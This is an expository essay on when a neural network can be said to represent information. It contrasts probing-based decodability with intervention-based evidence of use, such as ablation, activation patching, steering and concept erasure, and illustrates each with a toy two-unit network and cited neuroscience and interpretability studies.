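# Information Present and Information Used: When a Neural Network Can Be Said to Represent Something

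## What it means to say that a network represents something

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which training sets so that the function's outputs fit a body of examples. Nobody specifies what the function's intermediate quantities should mean. To explain a trained network's behaviour, researchers nevertheless describe some of these quantities as representing things, such as the part of speech of a word, the gender of a person in a story, or the number of objects in a picture. A representation, in this sense, is an internal state that stands for something.

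In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding imagines that BERT, a 2018 language model given extra training to judge whether sentences are grammatical, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. Whether this is true depends on what it means for a network to represent a word as a verb, and there is no settled answer. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains. *Intro to the Symposium*, Sprevak and Fallon's introduction to a collection of papers on the subject, reports a "marked lack of agreement" about what "representation" means. Harding notes that people in machine learning often call any internal state a "representation". Networks trivially have representations in that sense, but this doesn't help determine whether BERT represented "waltzes" as a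 verb.

### Activations, directions and the residual stream

A network computes in stages, called layers. A typical layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple function to each sum (replacing negative values with zero, for instance), and outputs the resulting list. An activation is the list that the network computes at one internal location for one input. Each number in it belongs to one unit, or neuron.

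An activation with *d* numbers is a point in a *d*-dimensional space. A direction is a line in that space, and a subspace is its flat equivalent in several dimensions. The projection of an activation on a direction is how far the activation lies along it. To calculate it, one multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. For the activation (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Many researchers work on the assumption that networks encode concepts as directions, with the projection measuring how strongly a concept is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

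Most of the language models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps an activation for each one, which every layer updates by adding to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. A layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms the information at one position. If *x*₀ is a token's starting activation, and *A* and *M* are what the two parts add, then after three layers, leaving aside some rescaling,

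*x*₃ = *x*₀ + *A*₁ + *M*₁ + *A*₂ + *M*₂ + *A*₃ + *M*₃.

Researchers say that a layer "reads" from the residual stream when it applies its weights to the stream, and "writes" to it when it adds its result back in. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so layers can pass each other different information in different subspaces. Its individual coordinates have no special status, because if one rotated the whole space and rotated every set of weights that touches it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. This is why researchers look for directions in the stream and do not expect each coordinate to have a meaning.

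Elhage and colleagues also point out that whatever a layer adds stays in the sum, whether or not anything reads it again, until a later layer cancels it. So the architecture alone makes it easy for information to be present but unused.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a classifier or regression that a researcher trains on a network's activations to predict some variable, leaving the network unchanged. The standard review, *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), defines the procedure formally. A network *f* maps an input *x* to an output *y*, and *f*ₗ(*x*) is its activation at layer *l*. The probe *g* maps *f*ₗ(*x*) to a property *z*. For example, the network might classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable, while the probe predicts each word's part of speech. The simplest probes are linear. They project the activation onto a learned direction and compare the result with a threshold.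 If a probe of a given kind predicts *z* on new inputs, *z* is decodable from that layer by that kind of probe.

This procedure doesn't use *y*. Belinkov considers this a main limitation of the method, since the researcher trains *f* and *g* separately and the probe's score reflects only the activation, not how the network later uses it. Early work largely ignored this limitation. Researchers took good scores to show that information was readable or extractable, and sometimes to show how the network performed its task.

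In an intervention, the experimenter changes an activation while the network runs, perhaps by removing part of it or swapping in a value from another input, and observes what happens to the output. Interventions provide evidence about whether a network uses information. A network uses information if the information's presence in an activation affects what the network goes on to compute in normal operation. The qualification about normal operation matters because an experimenter can push a network into states that it never reaches on its own.

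### A network with two hidden units

Suppose a network has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each either +1 or −1. Its two hidden units are *h*₁ = *a* and *h*₂ = *b*, and its output is 1 × *h*₁ + 0 × *h*₂, which equals *a*.

| *a* | *b* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output | Output with *h*₂ reversed | Output with *h*₁ reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
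| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

A probe can decode *b* perfectly from the sign of *h*₂, but the network does not use *b*. The weight on *h*₂ is zero, so reversing *h*₂ does not change the network's output.

Real networks can also contain information that a probe can read but the network does not use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies image models that count objects, and reports that a probe can accurately read the count from some final-layer activations that no longer affect the model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing components of a model's activations that only the probe used disrupted the probe's readings but did not change the model's behaviour.

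In the toy network the idle part is a single neuron, but it can also be a direction that spans several neurons. Suppose the hidden units are *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, and the output is half their sum, which is still *a*. Each neuron now carries information about both variables, and altering either neuron alone changes the output, but *b* still has no effect on it. When *a* is +1, reversing *b* from +1 to −1 in the hidden layer changes the units from (2, 0) to (0, 2), and half their sum is 1 both times. The idle direction is the one along which the first unit falls as the second rises by the same amount, and testing the neurons one at a time would miss it.

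Suppose the inputs to the plain version come from a source in which *a* and *b* agree 90% of the time, with each still +1 on half of all inputs. A probe for *b* trained on *h*₁ alone then predicts *b* with 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and *h*₁ carries about 0.53 of the one bit needed to determine *b*. But no connection runs from *b* to *h*₁, so changing *b* while holding *a* fixed leaves *h*₁ unchanged. The probe has picked up *a*, which predicts *b* only because the two are correlated in the inputs. Barez and colleagues mention a linguistic equivalent, in which a probe for part of speech succeeds by detecting how common a word is.

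Intervening on *h*₁ does not automatically settle which label is right. Reversing *h*₁ reverses the output, and a researcher who had already labelled it "the *b* unit" could take that as confirmation. Only the inputs on which *a* and *b* disagree, about 100 in every 1,000, can distinguish between the two labels. On those inputs, the probe is always wrong and the output always equals *a*.

### Four claims under one word

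"The network represents *b*" could therefore mean several things, some true of the toy network and others false. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, separates four aspects of representation. A state may carry information about something. That information may be useful, or relevant to the system's goals. It may be in a usable format, which later stages could process. And the system may actually use it. The paper then sorts existing ways of talking about representation into three levels, with usefulness and usable format sharing the second.

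At level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about. This standard is very permissive: a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The toy unit *h*₂ clearly represents *b* at this level. Whether *h*₁ also represents *b* in the 90% case is less clear, because Baker and colleagues require that the statistical dependence not be spurious. The correlation would hold in a larger sample from the same source, but it would vanish if the inputs came from a different one. Level 1 also tends to assign a state too many contents at once. For example, certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one, and by this standard they represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture.

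Level 2 concerns whether the system could use the information, which depends on the information's relevance to the task and on its format. The texture of a maze's walls is relevant to a rat looking for a place to climb out, but not to one looking for the way through. Format matters because information can be present but hard to extract. Signals leaving the retina contain the information needed to identify an object, but extracting it takes a great deal of further processing. In the toy network, the two hidden units together determine whether *a* and *b* agree, but a linear probe can get at most three of the four input combinations right, while a probe that can multiply *h*₁ by *h*₂ gets all four. Whether a format counts as usable therefore depends on the reader. Baker and colleagues give the example of an encrypted file, which one could say represents its original contents only for someone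 able to decrypt it. In practice, researchers usually assume a linear reader.

At level 3, a state counts as a representation only if the system uses it, so *h*₂, which the system does not use, represents nothing. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is drifting, many parts of its nervous system carry information about direction. Neuroscientists single out one area, MT, partly because interfering with it changes the monkey's decisions.

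In everyday use, "represent" also implies that the state has the job of standing for something and can therefore do that job badly. The "waltzes" example depends on this, since the word is a noun and the model supposedly represents it as a verb. Harding makes the possibility of misrepresentation one of three criteria, alongside information and use. Baker and colleagues don't give it a separate level in their scheme. Level 1 doesn't allow for error, while levels 2 and 3 each allow a version of it, and some of the philosophers they place at level 3 also require a history of selection behind the state's role.

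Baker and colleagues write that the later levels are "not necessarily more correct" than the earlier ones, and that activity can meet a later level without meeting an earlier one. When a mouse's brain runs through an imagined path in a maze that it has never explored, the activity may be useful for a future task without carrying information about the mouse's present surroundings. The levels also suit different work. An engineer building a brain-computer interface needs signals that a decoder can read, whether or not the brain currently uses them (though experiments on macaques suggest that the patterns that work best are largely ones already well established in the brain). Level 3 can also leave it unclear what is being represented. Researchers have known for decades that a frog's optic tectum, a visual area of its brain, responds to moving dark spots and mediates the strike at prey, but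 they still dispute whether it represents food or small moving objects.

This tolerance seems right to me as an account of scientific practice only if each claim gets evidence of its own kind.

Problems arise when researchers use evidence for one level to support a conclusion about another. At a 2024 neuroscience conference, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster to mark the level at which they think about representation and the level at which they publish. Some thought at level 3 and published at level 2, and nobody did the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that researchers interested in whether information is used could overclaim when their evidence shows only that it is usable.

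### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is only about the word "represent". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls information "represented" when it is decodable, and asks separately whether the network's computation uses it. By that definition *h*₂ represents *b*, but by Harding's criteria it does not, because the network does not use the information about *b* in *h*₂. The two sides could agree on every fact about the network, and stating which claim is meant would end the dispute.

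The disagreements about evidence are harder to resolve. Decoding *b* from *h*₂ shows that *h*₂ contains the information. Researchers disagree about whether the ease of decoding is ever evidence that the network uses it, and whether "represents" should require use at all.

Reversing *h*₁ changed the output, which shows that the unit has a causal effect but not whether it plays the role of *a* or *b*. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role in this way, and the views differ on what an intervention must achieve to establish a role.

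Reversing *h*₂ had no effect in the toy network because of a zero weight, which we can see directly. We can't see the reason so directly in a trained language model. Barez and colleagues warn that a model's behaviour may survive the removal of some information because a redundant copy or another pathway preserves it, so it is unclear what a failed intervention shows.

The views also differ on how much freedom an analyst can have before the result describes the analyst's tool more than the network. A probe trained to read from the hidden units whether *a* and *b* agree can score 75% or 100%, depending on what it is allowed to compute. Interventions leave the analyst similar freedom to choose which part of an activation to alter and how.

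## The view that decodable information is represented

Many researchers treat a successful probe as enough to say that a network or a brain area represents something. They reason that a brain or a network passes information about the world through successive stages, so understanding it requires knowing what information each stage contains and in what form. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, defend the intuition that we learn something important when we decode a perception from brain activity, although they add that decoding reveals "the products, not the process" of the brain's computation. Decoding claims can also be tested by checking whether the decoder predicts the variable on new data, and the same test works on neurons and artificial units.

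Supporters of the view can also point to states that matter before they have much effect on behaviour. Baker and colleagues describe a person who has memorised the sound of a foreign phrase without knowing its meaning. The stored pattern has little influence on how the person responds to the spoken language, so it represents nothing if representation requires use. But the person can learn from it, and it will help them reply once they know the language.

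### Why mutual information is too permissive

The usual way to make "contains information" precise is mutual information, from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The entropy *H*(*Y*) measures uncertainty about a variable *Y*, in bits: 1 bit for a fair coin, 0 for a value one already knows. *H*(*Y* | *Z*) is the average uncertainty about *Y* that remains after one learns *Z*. Mutual information is the difference:

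*I*(*Y*; *Z*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *Z*).

This formula gives the earlier figure of 0.53 bits for *h*₁, because learning *h*₁ reduces the uncertainty about *b* from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits.

This formula leaves out how hard it would be to work out *Y* from *Z*. That is a problem because processing can lose information about *Y* but can't add any. By the data processing inequality, if a stage computes *Z* from *X* alone, then *I*(*Y*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*) for any *Y*. Everything the visual system learns about the image in front of the eye comes through the retina, so no later area can carry more information from that image about which object is there than the retina does. If carrying information were enough for representation, the retina would represent object identity at least as well as any later area, and the pixels of a photograph would represent "cat" at least as well as any layer of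 a network that recognises cats.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give a linguistic version. Suppose we assign every possible sentence its own serial number. Because the number identifies the sentence exactly, it has at least as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's activations do, but it is far less useful. Some researchers concluded from the inequality that probing is not meaningful, while Hewitt and colleagues concluded that probes should not estimate mutual information.

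### Information that a limited reader can extract

Mutual information treats an encrypted file as no less informative than its original contents, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, address this by changing the measure to count only the information that a particular kind of reader could extract.

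The definition begins with a family *V* of probes, such as all linear ones. Given an input *x*, a probe *f* assigns a probability to each possible value of *Y*. Its penalty is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the true value, so a probe that was certain and right pays nothing, and one that said ½ pays 1 bit. *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) is the lowest average penalty that probes in the family can reach, and *H*ᵥ(*Y*) is the lowest they can reach without seeing *X*. The usable information, or *V*-information, is

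*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*).

The family *V* must include probes that ignore their input, so usable information is never negative. It equals mutual information if *V* contains every possible function. If *V* consists of linear predictions with a fixed spread of error, usable information equals the *R*² of linear regression, up to a scale factor.

In the toy network, the amount of usable information depends on the family of probes. Let all four combinations of *a* and *b* be equally likely, and let *Y* be whether they agree. The two hidden units determine *Y* completely, so they carry 1 bit of mutual information about it. For linear probes that output probabilities (logistic regressions), the usable information is 0, because any gain on some combinations is offset by losses on others, and no such probe does better on average than one that always outputs ½. With a threshold,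 a linear probe can still classify three of the four combinations correctly, so accuracy can be above chance even when usable information is 0. If a later unit computes *h*₁ × *h*₂, a linear probe on that unit can extract the full bit.

So computation can create usable information, and a later stage can represent object identity better than the retina does. This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, the processing adds no information and only makes existing information easier to use.

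Usable information is also easier to measure than mutual information, which is hard to estimate for long lists of numbers. Xu and colleagues prove upper limits on the error in estimating usable information when the family is simple enough. For a family of bounded linear probes, the limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so four times as much data halves it.

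The drawback is that any claim now depends on *V*, which the researcher chooses. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property, and say that the reasons for it should come from outside the theory of usable information. Researchers separately dispute how complex a probe can be before its success proves nothing.

### Conditional probing

A probe's score also needs a baseline. A common baseline *B* is a vector that depends only on the word, not on the sentence around it. Researchers train one probe on the baseline and another on a layer's activation *φ*(*X*), then subtract the first score from the second. Hewitt and colleagues show how this can mislead. Suppose a layer keeps only what the context adds. It records whether "waltzes" is a noun or a verb in this sentence, but discards the fact that "across" is a preposition. Few words are ambiguous,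 so a part-of-speech probe would do worse on this layer than on the baseline. The difference would be negative, even though the layer contains information that the baseline lacks.

Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

Perf([*B*; *φ*(*X*)]) − Perf([*B*; **0**]).

Here Perf is the probe's performance, the square brackets join two lists end to end, and **0** is a list of zeros that takes the layer's place. Information missing from the layer no longer lowers its score, which now reflects only what the layer adds to the baseline. If performance is the negative of the logarithmic penalty above, the difference estimates the usable information that the layer adds.

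Hewitt and colleagues tried this with linear probes on ELMo, a language model with two context-sensitive layers. The ordinary subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline came from losing information that the word itself already supplied. In RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers after its input layer, part-of-speech information not available from the input layer persisted much deeper than the ordinary subtraction had suggested. Conditioning on the input layer did not change the pattern across layers for the names of people and places, or for whether a sentence was favourable or unfavourable.

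### Why the reader is usually linear

The case for linear probes rests on how neurons work. To a first approximation, a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and fires if the sum passes a threshold. A linear classifier does the same. If it can read a variable from a population of neurons, a single neuron with connections to enough of that population could read it too. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, call a representation "explicit" when biological neurons could decode its content in a single step. The argument also applies to transformers, because each unit in a multi-layer perceptron first takes a weighted sum of the residual stream.

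DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, built an account of vision around this idea. About a million cells send signals from the retina to the brain, so one glimpse of a face is a point in a space of about a million dimensions. As the face turns, moves or comes closer, the point travels over a curved surface called the object's manifold. A linear classifier can tell Joe from Sam in every pose only if a flat boundary puts all of Joe's manifold on one side and all of Sam's on the other. No such boundary exists in the retina. The two manifolds are tangled like two sheets of paper crumpled together, but they don't cross, so the information is there. DiCarlo and Cox propose that the ventral stream, a series of brain areas from V1 (the first visual area of the cortex) to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), flattens and separates the manifolds step by step.

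Their main evidence came from about 200 neurons in the IT cortex of monkeys. Linear classifiers could read an object's category from these neurons within 300 milliseconds, despite changes in the object's position and size. The same classifiers failed on a simulated V1 population of equal size, so the classifiers alone could not explain the success on IT. Nonlinear classifiers did not do substantially better on IT, which suggests that most of the category information they could extract was already linearly decodable.

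Recordings from rats agree with the result from the simulated V1 population. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* tested how well a linear decoder could distinguish two objects using a neuron's responses to 23 views of each, and found that objects were more linearly separable in a later visual area than in V1.

To show that a brain area separates cats from dogs, researchers must train the decoder on some animals and test it on others. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that a linear decoder could tell one picture of a cat from one picture of a dog using the retina, because any two different pictures produce different patterns there. Even with many pictures, a decoder with one weight per neuron could learn the particular images and then succeed on new recordings of the responses to them.

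The linear probe is a rough substitute for the next stage. Baker and colleagues note that it may be too strict, since single neurons can perform some nonlinear operations. They add that it may also be too generous, since real neurons are sparsely connected and may not receive all the signals the probe combines. Sparse connections are less of a concern in a transformer, whose perceptron units usually have a weight for every coordinate of the residual stream.

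### Defining a neural code by what one can recover from it

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, go further and define representation as recoverability. They oppose causal accounts, on which a state represents whatever input caused it, regardless of the state's effect on the output. Suppose someone sees a rope and reports a snake. The rope caused the brain state, so on a causal account the state represents a rope, and the account cannot explain the mistake. Dreams are even harder for such an account to explain, because no outside object causes them, yet decoders trained on what people saw while awake have recovered some of what they later dreamed.

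A readout π is any procedure that takes an internal state *h* and returns a signal *s*, such as the name of an object. Onoo and colleagues say that *h* represents *s* if and only if π(*h*) = *s*. A state misrepresents when the readout differs from the truth about the input, provided that the system and readout together get at least two different signals right on other occasions. The state in the rope example therefore misrepresents the rope as a snake. The dreamer's state represents a dog if the readout returns "dog", but it isn't strictly an error because there was no stimulus to misrepresent.

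Many states can represent the same thing under this definition, and Onoo and colleagues measured how much those states can differ. They added noise to a network's activations and searched for the input whose own activation best matched the corrupted one. In the lower layers of VGG19, an image classifier, they could corrupt an activation until its correlation with the original fell to 0.3 and still recover an image that correlated at 0.9 or more with the original image. Lower layers of BERT gave similar results for text, but GPT-2 did not. Activations could be corrupted more for images that VGG19 classified correctly than for images it misclassified, though the comparison used only eight of each.

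How much the definition explains depends on the readout. In the rope example, π is the person's own report, which the brain produces using the state, so the readout already involves use. If π is an experimenter's decoder, the mistake may be the decoder's. In the toy network, for example, a probe predicts *b* from *h*₁. By the definition, *h*₁ represents *b* and misrepresents it on 100 inputs in every 1,000, although *b* has no connection to *h*₁. Onoo and colleagues chose the search in the experiments because it should find information about the input wherever it is present. It is therefore not the limited kind of reader that Xu and colleagues had in mind, and a readout that powerful brings back the problem with the retina.

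### What decodability is good for on any view

For some purposes, such as comparing layers, information need only be present in an accessible form. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, found that classes became steadily easier to separate linearly with depth, which they attributed to training that requires linear separability at the last layer. *LPASS* (2025), which concerns language models used to look for security vulnerabilities in code, describes probing each layer in the same way for simple properties, such as a program's line count.

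Another case is transfer to a new task, where an engineer reuses a network's activations and needs them to contain the right information in a usable format. Baker and colleagues observe that it doesn't matter whether the original network used that information, since the engineer will train new layers to use it.

Likewise, a probe that detects vulnerable code from a model's activations works if its warnings are correct on new programs, even if the model's own output doesn't reflect the flaw. Like the probe that read *b* from *h*₁, it does need the correlation it learned to persist.

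### Available information and information that is read

One objection to this view is that information can be available even if nothing uses it. Pohl, Barack and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a neural response is sensitive to a feature from whether it is functional, which requires the brain to use the response downstream. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, who are prominent users of decoding, also write that a representational interpretation implies use by downstream neurons, and that researchers who infer an explicit representation from linear decoding make a "tacit assumption" that such use occurs.

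Defenders can reply that the assumption is usually true. If information is relevant to the task and easy to decode, the system probably uses it. Baker and colleagues call this assumption reasonable, though not always justified. The untangling account gives it some support. Object identity starts out tangled and becomes linearly decodable only after several stages of processing, and it would be odd for a brain to do that processing if nothing used the result. The idle unit *h*₂ in the toy network is not a counterexample, because *b* is irrelevant to the network's task.

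But information can also be in linear form without any such processing. *h*₂, for example, only copies an input. DiCarlo and Cox simulated an IT population that separated two faces and also kept each face's pose in a readable form. Pose could help with other tasks but isn't needed to tell the faces apart, so whether it counts as relevant depends on how one describes the task.

The reply also changes the view it defends. If decodable information counts as represented because the system probably uses it, then decodability is evidence of representation rather than what defines it. That evidence is weaker the more often systems leave accessible, relevant information unused.

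## The view that information must affect the output

On the interventionist view, saying that a network uses *b* means that the network would go on to compute something different if the state carrying *b* were different. A probe doesn't change the network, so testing such a claim requires changing the state and observing what the network then computes.

This idea predates neural networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys theories that treat causes as means of manipulating effects. Neural networks suit these theories unusually well because a network is a chain of equations. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats an intervention as an edit to one or more of them. Suppose an input *x* gives a first activation *p* = *f*₁(*x*), then a second *q* = *f*₂(*p*), then the output *y* = *f*₃(*q*). To set *q* to zero, the experimenter replaces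 the second equation with *q* = 0 and leaves the third unchanged, so any change in *y* comes through *q*. Because this network has no internal randomness, the experimenter can run the same input with and without the edit and compare the outputs.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use a model's refusal of harmful requests to show what probing and intervention can each establish. A probe that predicts refusals from a layer shows that refusal is decodable there. If changing the layer changes how often the model refuses, intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect would hold for new kinds of prompt. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported.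 They attribute this more to the field's unsettled terminology than to its findings.

### Ablation

In an ablation, the experimenter runs the network up to some component, replaces the component's output, and lets the run continue. The choice of replacement determines which counterfactual the experiment tests.

Zero ablation tests what the network would do if the component added nothing. But zero may be an unusual value for that component, and *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out that an unusual value can itself act as a strong signal to later layers. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a dataset, which is the best general guess at an unknown value. It removes only the information that varies across the dataset, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. If every prompt is in English, for example, the average still reflects that.

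The mean can also be a value that the component never takes. In the toy network, *h*₁ is +1 or −1 equally often, so its mean is 0, and mean ablation gives an output of 0, which the network never otherwise produces. Resample ablation avoids this by replacing the component's value with its value on a randomly chosen input. The toy network's output is then right half the time.

### Patching a whole state or one direction

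Activation patching also takes a value from another input, but the experimenter chooses that input deliberately. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart. The experimenter measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeats the procedure at other locations. The counterfactual is what the model would output on the Colosseum prompt if this one activation had its value from the Louvre prompt.

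Ablating a state could disrupt the answer because the state carries information about the landmark or because it carries information about the language of the sentence. Patching between these two prompts changes only what differs between them. To look for the language instead, one could patch from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum. But patching misses whatever the two prompts share. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of prompts asking which country Angela Merkel and Joe Biden lead. Patching between them can locate what distinguishes the two politicians, but not a component that makes the answer a country.

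Whole-state patching replaces the entire activation, with everything it carries. A narrower version replaces only the projection on one direction. Let h_A be the activation on the source input, h_B the activation on the input under test, and v a direction of length 1. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the patched activation as

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v.

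If v = (0.6, 0.8), h_B = (3, 1) and h_A = (5, 2), then the projections on v are 2.6 for h_B and 4.6 for h_A, a difference of 2. The patched activation is (3, 1) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 2.6). Its projection on v is now 4.6, as on the source input, and its projection on the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) is still −1.8.

The experiment tests what would happen if the activation differed only along v. The outcome depends on v, which might come from a probe or from distributed alignment search, a method that learns the direction. The modified activation is also a mixture of two activations, and the network may never produce that mixture on its own.

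### Steering

The experimenter steers a model by adding a fixed vector to an activation, turning *h* into *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. This tests what the model would do if its state moved a chosen distance in a chosen direction, though the resulting state may be one that no input ever produces.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) conclude that steering can show how to control a network without showing how it reasons. Suppose the toy network had a third hidden unit that was 0 on every input, with an output weight of 5. Steering by adding 1 to the unit would raise the output by 5. Patching in the unit's value from any other input would replace 0 with 0 and leave the output unchanged. An experimenter could therefore control the network through a unit that carries no information for the network to use.

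### Concept erasure

In concept erasure, researchers try to remove a variable from an activation so that no linear probe can find it. They then ask how the network would behave without access to that variable.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a linear probe for the variable and remove from every activation the directions that the probe uses. A new probe may still succeed using other directions, so they repeat both steps on what remains until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common class. After 35 rounds on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small nonlinear network still reached 85%, so the method had hidden the distinction only from linear classifiers.

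*LEACE* (2023) replaces the loop with a formula. It proves that linear probes, scored by their average penalty as in usable information, can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every class. It is therefore enough to remove what makes the averages differ, and the formula does this with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase part of speech from a layer of BERT, while twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left some of the information readable. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that steering a model to delete a concept is a special case of LEACE, for activations whose coordinates have mean zero, equal variance and no correlation with one another. LEACE's guarantee, like INLP's, covers only linear probes, so *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also tests erased activations with nonlinear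 ones.

A further problem is that erasing *b* from the toy network can change the output, even though the output depends only on *a*. Suppose *a* and *b* agree 90% of the time, as before. INLP's first probe reads *b* from *h*₂, so the method removes *h*₂. A second probe can still predict *b* from *h*₁ with 90% accuracy, so INLP removes *h*₁ too, and the output is 0 on every input. LEACE changes the output less. The average of *h*₁ is 0.8 when *b* is +1 and −0.8 when *b* is −1, so LEACE replaces *h*₁ with *h*₁ − 0.8*h*₂ and *h*₂ with 0. The output becomes *a* − 0.8*b*, which falls from 1 to 0.2 when both inputs are +1.

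Both methods change the output of a network that does not use *b*. No linear erasure could avoid this, because the output itself predicts *b*.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which linguistic properties BERT relies on. They anticipated this kind of problem and added two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions, to see how much damage any removal does. The second supplies the true value of the erased property and retrains the later layers. If performance returns, the loss of that property is enough to account for the damage.

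The second control would reveal the problem with INLP in the toy network, since *b* alone recovers *a* only 90% of the time, but it would not reveal the problem with LEACE. A retrained output layer could add 0.8*b* back to *a* − 0.8*b* and recover *a* exactly, which would look like evidence that the network had depended on *b*. If erasing a variable has an effect, then, the network uses that variable or something correlated with it.

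### Necessary and sufficient states

A state is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, and sufficient if restoring the state brings the behaviour back. Heimersheim and Nanda match each property to a direction of patching, which copies a state from one run of the network into another. The clean run uses a prompt that produces the behaviour, and the corrupted run uses an altered prompt. Copying a state from the corrupted run into the clean run ("noising") tests whether the state is necessary, and copying from clean to corrupted ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient.

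The two tests can disagree. Suppose a component C is active only when A and B are both active, and the corrupted prompt switches A and B off. Noising A alone switches C off, so A is necessary. Denoising A alone leaves B off, so C stays off and A is not sufficient. If either A or B alone can activate C, the results reverse. Noising A leaves C on because B is still active, and denoising A is enough to restore C.

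Sufficiency is also weak evidence of where a computation happens. A state late in the network already contains the results of earlier layers, so copying it can restore the answer even if the computation happened elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues add that other pathways may also be sufficient, so a successful patch does not show that the patched pathway is the only mechanism.

They also argue that necessity is a claim about what would have happened on a particular input, and that such claims are largely unverifiable without further supervision. This seems too strict for a network with no internal randomness, because one can run the same input again with the state changed. Which replacement value to use and which other states to hold fixed remain open questions.

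The replacement value can greatly affect the result. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared zero, mean and resample ablation on the same sets of components. When it removed the components that seemed to produce a prediction, the three methods agreed to within seven percentage points. When it kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. Zeros did best because they also removed components outside the tested set that had been suppressing the answer.

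*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) scored both properties on each example, testing models that process images and text on questions whose answer was a capital city. Components related to the capital were necessary more often than components related to its country. With the broader sets of directions for the capital, nearly all the examples that passed the test of necessity also passed the other test.

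### A drop in performance and a predicted change

Most damage to a network makes it worse at most tasks. If ablating a component lowers accuracy on one task, the component may do something specific to that task or something that every task needs.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five language models. They then compared the effect of ablating a task's own circuit with the effect of ablating other tasks' circuits. When the circuits consisted of whole attention heads and perceptron blocks, ablating the task's own circuit had a larger effect by only 0.7 percentage points under one method of selecting components, and 5.4 under another. For circuits of individual neurons, the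 gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points. A drop in performance on a task after ablating a large component is therefore weak evidence that the component serves that task.

The size of a drop in performance is also hard to interpret. *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models and measured how badly they then predicted text. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69, so the loss of dimensions alone did not cause the damage. But an older erasure method raised the error to 3.24, worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency. A researcher who used only that method would have overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech.

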